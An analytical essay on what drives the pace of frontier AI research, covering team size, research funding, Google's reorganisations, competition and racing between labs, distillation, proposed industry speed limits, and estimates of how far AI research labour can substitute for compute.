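D = (n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

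Among later papers, n₁ cite the paper but none of its references, n₂ cite both, and n₃ cite only its references. If these counts are 60, 20 and 20, D is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4. A score near 1 means that later authors treat the paper as a new starting point, while a score near −1 means they treat it as an addition to older work.

As teams grew from one member to 50, their papers fell by 70 percentile points on this measure, software projects by 50 and patents by 30. Most of the drop appeared even when the same individuals moved between smaller and larger teams, so differences in the people small teams attract and the topics they choose explain only part of it.

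Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli later disputed the measure, arguing that longer reference lists lower D regardless of how original a paper is. They found that team size had only a very small effect. Even if the original result is right, a lab shouldn't necessarily keep every team small. People may form large teams because they already know what they want to build, and training a frontier model is that kind of job. If Anthropic is right that most progress is incremental, a lab would want many of its people in teams that are good at developing existing ideas.

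Researchers also need time to try things that might not work. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared 73 life scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had started funding in the mid-1990s with winners of prestigious early-career prizes, weighted to resemble the Hughes scientists before their appointment. The institute funds people rather than projects, for five years at a time, and is fairly tolerant of failure at the first review. The prizewinners relied mainly on government grants, which were shorter, required more specific plans and were harder to renew after a failure.

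The Hughes scientists published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, which is consistent with taking more risks. But they also had more money, and the institute chose them for their promise, which the weighting may not have fully accounted for. It's therefore unclear from the study how much of the gain came from patience alone.

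A five-year promise of research freedom would outlast several generations of AI models, so a frontier lab would probably have to offer a shorter one. It would also have to decide how much compute to give the researchers. Fifty small failed experiments use little compute, but few labs could as easily accept a failed training run that occupied most of their chips for a month.

### Google's two reorganisations

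In April 2023, Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind, a London lab it had bought in 2014, and put DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis in charge. Both groups had been training their own large language models, so the merger gave Google a chance to end duplicated work and combine their compute. The first Gemini model came out that December, and by 2025 Gemini models led several popular benchmarks.

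The merger may well have helped, but Google was also spending far more on chips and had a new reason to hurry because of ChatGPT. The merged lab later fell behind again under broadly the same structure, and by August 2026 Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late. The merger alone therefore can't explain both the good years and the bad one.

Google reorganised again that month. Hassabis became chairman of Google DeepMind and handed daily management to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, who reports directly to Google's chief executive, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). Eight weeks later Google unveiled Gemini 4, ending what Mills's *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (2026) calls "a long gap at the top of Google's model lineup". Within a few weeks, by early December, Google DeepMind had followed it with more Gemini 4 models, a decision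 model, agent tools and a generator of interactive worlds, according to 凤凰网科技's *从研究实验室到AI产品工厂，DeepMind正在改变谷歌* (2026).

The new structure can't have contributed much to Gemini 4, because Hassabis had already praised the model's progress in his note to staff on the day of the change. The number of releases is also a poor measure of research speed, because several product teams had joined Google DeepMind over the previous few years, and some of what it now releases might once have come from another part of Google.

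Observers disagreed about what had been wrong at Google. Stratechery's *Nvidia's Risky Business* quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which blamed departures from the reinforcement learning teams, poor allocation of compute, and a slow, timid culture. SemiAnalysis put Google's chance of reaching the state of the art again at zero, which looks far too confident now that Gemini 4 is among the strongest public models. Stratechery suggests instead that Hassabis had other priorities. He saw world models, which learn to simulate an environment, as the path to general AI, while Anthropic concentrated on text and code.

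The effects of a lab's organisation are hard to separate from those of its compute supply. Stratechery mentions reports that Google's researchers were very short of compute while Google Cloud sold capacity to outsiders. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 20% of the AI chips Google ships from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic. A researcher at Google DeepMind could thus be short of chips because the lab shares them badly, or because its parent company can earn more by selling them.

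The August change isn't enough to separate these explanations, because the leader, the reporting line and several senior researchers all changed at about the same time, and the research priorities may have changed too. Comparing Google with OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't separate them either, because the companies also differ in money, staff and compute. With only a few frontier labs and at least as many possible causes, several explanations will fit the record equally well. Companies also tend to reorganise after a bad period, when some recovery would be likely even without the reorganisation.

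Experimenters can compare ways of organising research more cleanly with AI agents than with people, because they can give the same model the same task and change how the agents work together. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared three arrangements on seven combinations of task and model. In every combination, agents that had specialised roles and shared their experience wrote the fastest GPU programs. Their programs took 1.9% to 27.5% less time to run than those of agents working independently, and 1.3% to 33.9% less than those of agents that shared experience without roles. Because the second maximum is larger, sharing without roles must have been worse than not sharing in at least one combination. Indiscriminate sharing can make agents settle on one approach too early, and a human lab where everyone follows the same promising result could have the same problem. But these agents could tell which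 approach was working much more easily than most research teams can, because a computer can time a GPU program almost at once.

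## How competition between labs changes the pace

Both of Google's reorganisations came when rivals seemed to be ahead, as people who think competition sets the pace would expect. They think a lab in no danger of being overtaken would raise less money, buy fewer chips and tolerate longer delays, even if its researchers were just as good. Rivalry affects the pace mainly by changing how much of the other inputs a lab gets and how it uses them.

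A change that speeds up one lab may do little for the field as a whole, and might even slow it down.

| What rivalry leads to | Effect on the lab itself | Effect on all labs together |
|---|---|---|
| More investment in compute | Faster research | Faster, but less so if labs mostly outbid each other for the same chips |
| Earlier releases | Earlier income, less time for testing | Little direct effect on research, though rivals can copy sooner |
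| Spread of methods | Followers speed up, leaders lose some of their advantage | Faster |
| Secrecy | A longer lead | Slower |
| Duplicated experiments | Wasted compute | Slower |

Competition probably affects the pace of research most by increasing investment. Chip factories can't expand quickly, so some of the extra money only raises chip prices. But AI research still speeds up if labs outbid companies that would have used the chips for something else, and high prices give manufacturers a reason to build more. Competition also raises researchers' pay and probably lengthens their hours.

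### Two labs and a prize

Suppose two labs are competing to be first with a new kind of model, and coming first is worth $40 billion more than coming second. Each lab decides how much extra to spend on the race, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total. A lab that spends x billion dollars while its rival spends y can expect to gain:

expected gain = 40 · x / (x + y) − x

The lab should keep adding money until the last dollar raises the expected prize by a dollar, which happens when x = √(40y) − y.

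| Rival spends | Lab's best response | Lab's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5.3 billion | 84% |
| $2.5 billion | $7.5 billion | 75% |
| $10 billion | $10 billion | 50% |
| $22.5 billion | $7.5 billion | 25% |
| $40 billion | Nothing | 0% |

When the rival raises its spending from $1 billion to $10 billion, the lab finds it worthwhile to nearly double its own. Beyond $10 billion, more spending by the rival discourages the lab, which eventually gives up.

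Both labs end up spending $10 billion, because at that level neither can gain by changing its spending alone. Each wins half the time and expects to gain $10 billion. If both spent $2.5 billion, each would still win half the time and would expect to gain $17.5 billion. But either lab could then raise its spending to $7.5 billion and expect to gain $22.5 billion, so the lower spending wouldn't last without an agreement that both could enforce.

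In this example, rivalry quadruples spending. If research grows with the square root of spending, each lab does twice as much research as it would in the cheaper race. The field gains less than that if both labs keep their results secret and discover the same things.

Each lab spends in proportion to the gap in rewards between first and second place, and in other fields that gap can be fairly small. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams of structural biologists who lost a race to publish were only 2.6% less likely to publish their work, although they got less attention than the winners. The gap for AI labs is unknown, and it depends on what their leaders believe. A leader who expects the first lab with fully automated research to pull ahead permanently will see a huge reward for coming first, even if the second-placed lab is doing well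 today.

### Competition and innovation in other industries

Economists have found a similar rise and fall in real companies. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) studied 311 companies listed in London between 1973 and 1994. It measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. It measured competition in each of 17 industries as one minus the average profit margin after subtracting the cost of capital, so an industry with a margin of zero scores 1, which represents perfect competition.

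Innovation increased with competition up to a score of about 0.95, or a profit margin of roughly 5%, and then decreased, a pattern economists call an inverted U. On the fitted curve, weighted patents are about 36% lower at a margin of 10% than at the peak, and about 44% lower at a margin of zero.

Innovation can also affect competition, since a successful inventor may drive rivals out. To deal with this, Aghion and colleagues used changes in competition caused by government policy, such as privatisations and the European single market, and the curve hardly changed. It also had the same shape when they measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, but fewer companies reported their spending and the result was not statistically significant.

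In one explanation, the effect of competition depends on how far apart the companies are technically. Companies at about the same technical level earn little when competition is fierce, so they have a lot to gain by getting ahead. A company that is far behind has less reason to try, because fierce competition would keep its profits low even if it caught up.

Frontier labs are hard to place on this curve because it measures competition by profit. Epoch AI says research costs are the main reason AI companies weren't yet profitable in early 2026, and a loss would put a company beyond perfect competition on this scale. The explanation for the curve is more useful here than its measure of competition. Several leading labs are close enough that any of them could hope to pull ahead, so rivalry probably makes them work harder. A developer with a tenth of their compute might do better by selling cheap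 models than by trying to build the most capable one, a possibility Epoch AI raises for Chinese companies.

### Faster work of lower quality

A lab can also release a model sooner by cutting testing short. Suppose another month of testing would make a model 5% more valuable, but the lab would lose 60% of that value if a rival released something similar first. If the chance of that happening during the month is 5%, waiting raises the model's expected value by about 2%. If the chance is 10%, waiting lowers it by about 1%, so the lab should release now.

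Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, looked for this trade-off in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Few other sciences keep such good records of both time and quality. A public database records when each team collected its X-ray data and when it submitted the finished structure, along with objective measures of each structure's quality.

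Hill and Stein counted a race whenever a second team had submitted a structure of the same or a very similar protein before the winner's structure became public. This count leaves out cases where scientists feared a race that didn't happen. Hill and Stein therefore also estimated how promising each protein was, using what scientists already knew about it to predict how many citations its structure would attract. About 10% of proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations ended up in a race, compared with 6% of those at the 10th percentile.

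Promising proteins might also be harder to work on. To account for this, Hill and Stein used structural-genomics groups as a comparison. These are publicly funded teams that try to cover as many proteins as possible and publish few papers. They had less reason to hurry, and they spent slightly longer on promising proteins.

| Promising proteins compared with unpromising ones | Time from X-ray data to submission | Quality |
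|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teams | About 2.5 months shorter (11%) | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| Ordinary teams, after subtracting the difference among structural-genomics groups | Over 4 months shorter (20%) | 0.4 standard deviations lower |

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment that asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Those who read that another team was probably working on the same thing expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who read that they were probably alone. The group with a likely rival also planned slightly fewer checks. Scientists in other fields, from ecology to optics, also said they would finish sooner if they had a rival.

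Other teams eventually fixed most of the quality problems, but they usually had to repeat the whole experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The field therefore got its first results a few months sooner, but often needed a second experiment to get good ones. Hill and Stein's timing data also leave out the work of growing a protein crystal, which can be the slowest part of a project.

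They expect similar results in fields where people agree on which projects are promising, where coming second is a serious loss, and where extra time reliably improves the work. Frontier labs probably meet the first two conditions, since they follow many of the same benchmarks and want many of the same customers. The third depends on the kind of work. Another month of safety testing should usually make a model better, but another month on a new training method may achieve nothing. Labs can also improve a model after releasing it, so a rushed release does less harm than a rushed protein structure. A rushed experiment is more dangerous if the lab bases its next large training run on the result.

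### OpenAI's "code red"

On 1 December 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Goldman (2025) describes it as a reaction to Google's Gemini 3 and to growing competition from other labs. Google had declared its own code red three years earlier, when ChatGPT seemed to threaten its search business.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and moved resources to it, delaying work on agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025) lists the aims as faster responses, better reliability and more personalisation. A week later, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said much of the effort was meant to make the models improve faster in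 a few chosen areas. He also promised new releases fairly soon.

Competition clearly changed OpenAI's priorities, but there is little evidence that it sped up the company's research. Most of the memo's aims concerned the product. Anything OpenAI released within a few weeks of the memo must have been well under way already, and SiliconANGLE reported that a new flagship reasoning model was in development by then. None of these reports gives the number of experiments the company ran, or of useful results it got, before and after the memo. Delaying work on agents might even have slowed some research, since agents later took over much of the company's engineering.

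A faster rise in the capability of OpenAI's models during 2026 wouldn't show whether competition had sped up research, because the company also roughly tripled its compute budget that year and its coding agents got much better.

Google's alarm at ChatGPT is a more plausible case of rivalry changing research itself. Within about five months of ChatGPT's release, Google merged its two main AI labs, and it then spent far more on chips. Even so, a Google model didn't cause similar alarm at OpenAI for three years. If competition does speed up research, it may do so mainly through changes like these, which are slow to take effect.

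### How methods spread

The response to OpenAI's o1 is a clearer example of rivalry redirecting research than either code red. o1 was the first reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering. Several other labs produced reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. Just knowing that a method works lets a lab commit people and chips to it with much less risk.

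A small academic team did something similar with AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system. The team knew only the general outline of the design, but within seven months it had built a system that scored about 80% on one measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%.

Labs learn from each other through published papers, gossip and people who change jobs. Secrecy slows this learning and hides failures. Hill and Stein note that scientists who don't disclose dead ends cause others to waste effort on them. Five labs working in secret could each spend money testing the same bad idea. Epoch AI's spending figures suggest that copying removes only part of this cost, since MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

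A lab that expected its rivals to copy every discovery for free would have less reason to pay for research. Some secrecy may therefore support overall progress by letting the leading labs earn back what they spend, though nobody has worked out how much secrecy would be best.

### Catching up with a tenth of the compute

Epoch AI asked whether labs with about a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up by using it more efficiently. They can only do so if the efficiency gains go mostly to the smaller labs. Suppose the leader has 1,000 units of compute and a follower has 100. A method that makes both three times as efficient leaves them with 3,000 and 300 units of effective compute, which is still a tenfold gap. If only the follower has the method, the gap shrinks to about 3.3-fold.

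A lab that is behind could try to invent better methods itself. Labs short of chips have more reason to take risks on ideas that save compute, and a failed training run costs less when it is small. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention may be an example. But leading labs can test more ideas, pay researchers more and benefit more from methods that work best at scale, so Epoch AI expects them to innovate at least as fast as the labs behind them.

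Copying the leaders' methods helps more, but leaders can copy too, especially from followers who publish their models. Researchers also move between leaders and followers in both directions. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still have to train a model with it, which might take three months. Epoch AI cites an economic estimate that a company's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%. Market value isn't the same as research progress, but an effect of that size is unlikely to make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

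The third method is to train on the outputs of a leader's model, which the industry loosely calls distillation. It needs surprisingly little data. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from its R1 model. One with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 94% on a mathematics benchmark and 62% on difficult science questions, compared with 97% and 72% for R1. Another, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science. MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude, which would be enough to improve a model noticeably.

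Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes the gap several times smaller but doesn't close it. Models trained this way may do well on particular benchmarks and worse elsewhere. They still need a lot of training by trial and error to reason well in many settings. A leader can also keep its best model private.

Distillation may put pressure on the leading labs, even though it does not advance the frontier directly. If followers stay a few months behind instead of a few years, a leader that slows down soon loses its advantage. This pressure could weaken as AI does more of the research, because labs with more chips can run more copies of the best models. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stays the same.

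### Limits that rivals would share

By late 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were saying that rivalry made it hard to slow down. In September, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted the race to slow. In November, the company's chief scientist called for industry-wide limits based partly on how well a model predicts text (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development*, 2026).

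A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that labs would have to show they had adequate safeguards before each increase. OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, also says that commercially "competition drives progress". OpenAI argues that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, whereas under shared rules each lab would know what its rivals had to do.

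Anthropic had made a similar argument in June. It said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but that a pause by one lab would mostly change which lab was in front. It also warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a lab that secretly continued could take the lead. The two labs in the example face the same problem, since either could gain another $5 billion by breaking a low-spending agreement.

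On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Both companies have reasons to say these things whether or not they are true. Blaming rivals makes a fast pace look unavoidable, and a shared limit might suit companies that are already ahead. Delays that put them at a disadvantage are better evidence. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for similar reasons, and that this put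 it at a competitive disadvantage.

So rivalry doesn't force a lab to go as fast as it can, but these delays are short. If time horizons double every four months and a lab makes no progress for six weeks, a rival that started at the same level would end up with a time horizon about 27% longer. Anthropic would probably fall behind by less, because it can keep doing other research while it waits.

Unlike the proposed cap on research compute, OpenAI's proposal would limit how capable models become. Labs could still race to reach each threshold and then to show that their safeguards were good enough. OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but hasn't said exactly where the threshold would be or how a lab would pass. Competition might then speed up research on monitoring, but it might also lead labs to rush the check, as structural biologists rushed work on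 their most promising proteins.

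## How far research labour can replace compute

To stay ahead of its rivals, a lab can add research labour, chips or both, and AI agents have made labour much easier to add. How much the extra labour helps depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. People who think compute sets the pace expect researchers to run out of ways to learn more from the same chips, which implies a σ below 1. People who stress skill or attention tend to think better ideas and better-designed experiments can keep making up for a shortage of chips, which implies a σ close to 1 or above it.

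Nobody has published an experiment that measures σ at a frontier lab. The available figures come from labs' purchases, factories and thought experiments, and they range from about 0 to well over 2.

### How the ceiling moves

If σ is below 1, extra labour can speed up research only to a certain point. Forethought calculates this ceiling from ρ, the exponent in the CES function. If labour and compute have equal weights and compute stays fixed, then:

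speed of progress = (0.5 · L^ρ + 0.5)^(1/ρ)

Here L is the amount of labour, and today's labour and speed are both set to 1. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. At ρ = −0.2, the speed therefore approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32, so even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would make progress at most about 30 times as fast as today.

| ρ | σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 1,000,000 | Ceiling |
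|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

Increasing σ from 0.71 to 0.91 raises the ceiling from about 6 to more than 1,000 but hardly changes the effect of ten times the labour. An estimate of σ that is off by 0.1 could therefore be good enough for predicting the next year or two but almost useless for predicting the ceiling.

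Forethought thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, mainly because it finds a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible. It argues that very capable AI researchers could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and optimise every part of the software. The five lab researchers described earlier, who imagined 900 times the labour, gave speed-ups ranging from 2 to 20. Their answers are only a rough check, because they fit nearly every value of ρ in dispute. With that much labour, a ρ of −1 gives a twofold speed-up, −0.2 gives tenfold and −0.1 gives 17-fold.

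The ceiling also depends on the weights. Compute's weight is the percentage by which research would rise today if the lab had 1% more compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates this weight at about two thirds for OpenAI, based on the share of research spending that goes to compute. With that weight and a ρ of −0.2, the ceiling falls from 32 to about 8.

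### How labs responded to cheaper chips

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for frontier labs. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had no good measure of how much research each lab produced, so they looked at what the labs bought. If a lab chooses the cheapest mix of labour and compute for the research it wants, then:

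ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a lab can replace research labour with compute, or the reverse. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a lab will use about 3 times as much compute per employee when σ is 0.5, 10 times as much when σ is 1, and 100 times as much when σ is 2. The share of its budget that goes to compute will fall when σ is 0.5, stay the same when it is 1, and rise when it is 2.

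Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the labs bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) at 2.58, which would make it easy to substitute one for the other.

Their other model replaces compute with the number of experiments a lab can run near the size of its largest training runs. Suppose chips become ten times cheaper while training runs grow 100-fold. An experiment of a given relative size then costs ten times as much. In this model, labs appear to be spending more on compute because experiments have become more expensive, whereas in the raw-compute model they appear to be buying more compute because it has become cheaper. The estimate of σ in this model is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which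 would mean that labs need researchers and experiments in fixed proportions.

| Data | Observations | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labs and years | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all these variations as similar to their main results. That is true of the frontier-experiments model, but the raw-compute model is less stable. Calculating compute prices differently lowers its estimate of σ from above 1 to 0.89, and its estimate for 2020 onwards is too uncertain to rule out a σ below 1.

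The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. The ratio may be far off, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year went to experiments. That would be nine times as much as the final training runs used, though the two figures may define training differently. An error in the ratio would affect σ only if it changed over time.

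The fixed ratio is a particular problem for the frontier-experiments model, because the number of frontier-sized experiments depends on research compute divided by training compute. Assuming that ratio is fixed makes the number of experiments constant, so only headcount can respond to prices. A σ near 0 therefore means only that headcount didn't vary much with relative prices among labs with training runs of a given size. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

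The other data are also thin. The headcounts include product and operations staff as well as researchers. Wages for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years come from financial statements, but many of the rest come from job advertisements and salary websites.

The method also assumes that a lab can buy as much labour or compute as it likes at the going price, but a lab can't triple its research staff in a year without spending a lot on recruitment and training. If labs bought chips because they couldn't hire quickly enough, the raw-compute model would overstate how easily one can replace the other. Bulk discounts could bias the estimate in the same direction. If the largest buyers' discounts grew over time, the price they paid for compute fell further than the rental prices in the data, and labs responded less strongly to each fall in price than the model implies.

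The choice between the two models depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with training runs. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider this unresolved. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and they might get better at it.

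Whitfill and Wu show that if compute is fixed and σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, is below 1, adding AI researchers can't make progress explosive unless it would also become explosive with a constant number of human researchers. They find the latter implausible. Forethought replies that better algorithms increase the number of experiments a lab can run as well as its research labour. A lab that doubles the efficiency of its methods can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. But if it instead gives each experiment a fixed fraction of the compute used in its largest training run, it can't run any more than before.

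A σ of 1 or more removes the ceiling but doesn't guarantee an explosion. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates that doubling research effort eventually multiplies the efficiency of AI software by between 2^1.2 and 2^1.9. Exponents above 1 would let fully automated research accelerate if nothing else held it back. But Ho and Whitfill point out that if σ is 1, compute stays fixed and compute has a weight of two thirds, labour supplies only a third of the effect. This brings all the exponents below 1, so progress slows over time.

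### An estimate borrowed from factories

Before Whitfill and Wu, people mostly borrowed their estimate of σ from manufacturing. Oberfield and Raval estimated that σ between labour and capital in American factories was about 0.7. Epoch AI used this to argue that a lab with fixed compute would hit a bottleneck before its software became ten times as efficient. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, a 2026 paper on labour markets in developing countries, gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7 from a later version of Oberfield and Raval's study and notes that these estimates concern traditional capital rather than AI. With equal weights, that range would put the ceiling between 2 and about 6.

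Research differs from manufacturing in ways that probably raise σ. A lab can often learn something from a tiny model, while a factory can't learn what it needs by making a washing machine a thousandth of the size. Factory studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was a sixfold speedup, about the maximum that the factory figure implies for an unlimited number of ordinary workers.

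The factory estimates also come from studies in which the ratio of labour to capital often varies only about twofold, while automated research could raise a lab's labour a thousandfold. These studies usually measure what happens within a few years, and estimates over longer periods tend to be higher. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because companies eventually invent production methods that suit the inputs they have. That might take a factory decades, but Forethought thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise a lab in days or weeks.

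These differences are good reasons to expect a σ above 0.7 for AI research, but we can't tell from them whether it is 0.8 or 1.2.

### A lab with an abacus

Another objection to a low σ starts with an imaginary lab that has today's researchers, but whose only computer is a person with an abacus. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, the formula implies that replacing the abacus with modern chips, which are many trillions of times faster, would speed up AI research by at most six times. This is absurd, since the lab could hardly train a model at all before it got the chips. The same argument works in reverse for a lab with a huge cluster and one slow researcher.

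Defenders of a low σ can answer that equal weights would be wrong for the abacus lab, because another researcher there would add almost nothing while more compute would be extremely valuable. If 1% more compute would give the lab 0.999% more research, then under the formula with the same ρ, more compute could speed up its research by a factor of more than 30 million. Equal weights make more sense for today's labs, which spend heavily on both researchers and chips.

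A ρ of −0.4 is harder to reconcile with the history of AI research. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, an essay from May 2025, points out that compute for AI research had grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012. If labour grew 100-fold over the same period, compute per researcher grew 100,000-fold. With that ρ and weights that are equal now, 10% more researchers in 2012 would have produced only about 0.1% more research. That is hard to believe, because a handful of people were making large advances with a few chips at the time.

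The objection is much weaker if the scarce input is frontier-sized experiments, because labs can't run millions of times as many of those as they could in 2012. Forethought argues that the number the world can run has fallen, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips. It says that algorithmic progress should have slowed if such experiments were essential, and that it hasn't.

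In the comments on the 2025 essay, critics argued that large experiments are important. One guessed that labs test new training methods with at least a hundredth of the compute they will use for the final model. Another doubted that anyone could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on GPT-2. The author replied that if results never carried over to larger models, old inventions such as the Transformer would have stopped being useful long ago.

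The author also suggested that a lab that can't run enough large experiments could plan a final training run with a thousandth of the compute it could otherwise use, and then run many experiments close to that size. This would give up the equivalent of about four years of algorithmic progress. If automated researchers could make up those years quickly, the number of frontier-sized experiments would limit the lab much less than the −0.10 estimate implies. But the plan fails if the most useful methods work only at the larger scales the lab has given up.

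### The slow corporation

The main argument in the 2025 essay compares three imaginary companies that use the same total amount of compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a frontier lab | Similar to a frontier lab that hired quickly | Equal to the world's 100 best |
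| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in years of one H100 | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp is a future frontier lab. AutomatedCorp represents a lab with 200,000 AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people, so each has 50 years of working time in one calendar year. SlowCorp's staff get only a week to do what NormalCorp does in a year.

Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve much less than NormalCorp. The essay's guess is that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of the year to match SlowCorp's total progress. If slower, fewer and less skilled researchers would cut progress at least tenfold, then faster, more numerous and more skilled ones should raise it by a similar factor. The essay's best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress 20 times as fast as NormalCorp. Anyone who expects a much smaller speed-up has to explain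 why extra labour would stop being useful at almost exactly the level today's labs happen to have.

One possible explanation is that labs have already balanced their inputs. The essay compares this to a wheat farm, which would lose most of its crop with a hundredth of its usual water but wouldn't grow much more with 100 times the usual amount. The author doubts this explains much, because the field has kept progressing while compute per researcher changed enormously, and because a lab can't hire staff who think 50 times as fast.

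A better explanation, from critics of the essay, is that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher but uses methods developed for a lab with far fewer. A normal training run takes longer than a week, so SlowCorp couldn't finish one. If AI research had always had such slow staff, labs would have invented training runs that finish in a day and automated much more of the search for good settings. SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp, but perhaps not by a factor of ten.

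Some of SlowCorp's disadvantage therefore comes from the sudden change, and AutomatedCorp wouldn't gain a matching advantage from a sudden change in the other direction. AutomatedCorp's methods would also be badly suited to its new mix of labour and compute, though it would have plenty of labour to fix them. This criticism weakens the case for a speed-up of at least ten times, but it doesn't support any particular upper limit on the speed-up, since nobody knows how productive a well-adapted SlowCorp would be.

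Another reader thought a factor of 10 was more likely than a factor of 20, because 1,000 research groups might make each of the same 20 discoveries 50 times. The essay already allows for a good deal of duplication, and most of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from the speed and skill of its researchers rather than their number.

### Greenblatt's formula for smaller speed-ups

Labs' current gains from AI are far smaller than AutomatedCorp's, and people can estimate their effect without settling what happens at the limit. Ryan Greenblatt does this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, using a Cobb-Douglas function:

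speed of algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

"Labour" here means serial labour acceleration, which is how many times faster all staff would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it. A serial acceleration of four is worth more than having four times as many employees, because the larger staff would duplicate some work and have to coordinate. It also requires everything staff do, including meetings and thinking as well as coding, to go four times as fast.

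If a lab's staff become four times as fast and its experiment compute stays the same, algorithmic progress becomes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of overall AI progress to algorithms and the rest to more training compute, which faster staff don't change. Overall progress therefore becomes 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75, times as fast.

Greenblatt considers exponents on labour of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too, with compute's exponent changing to match.

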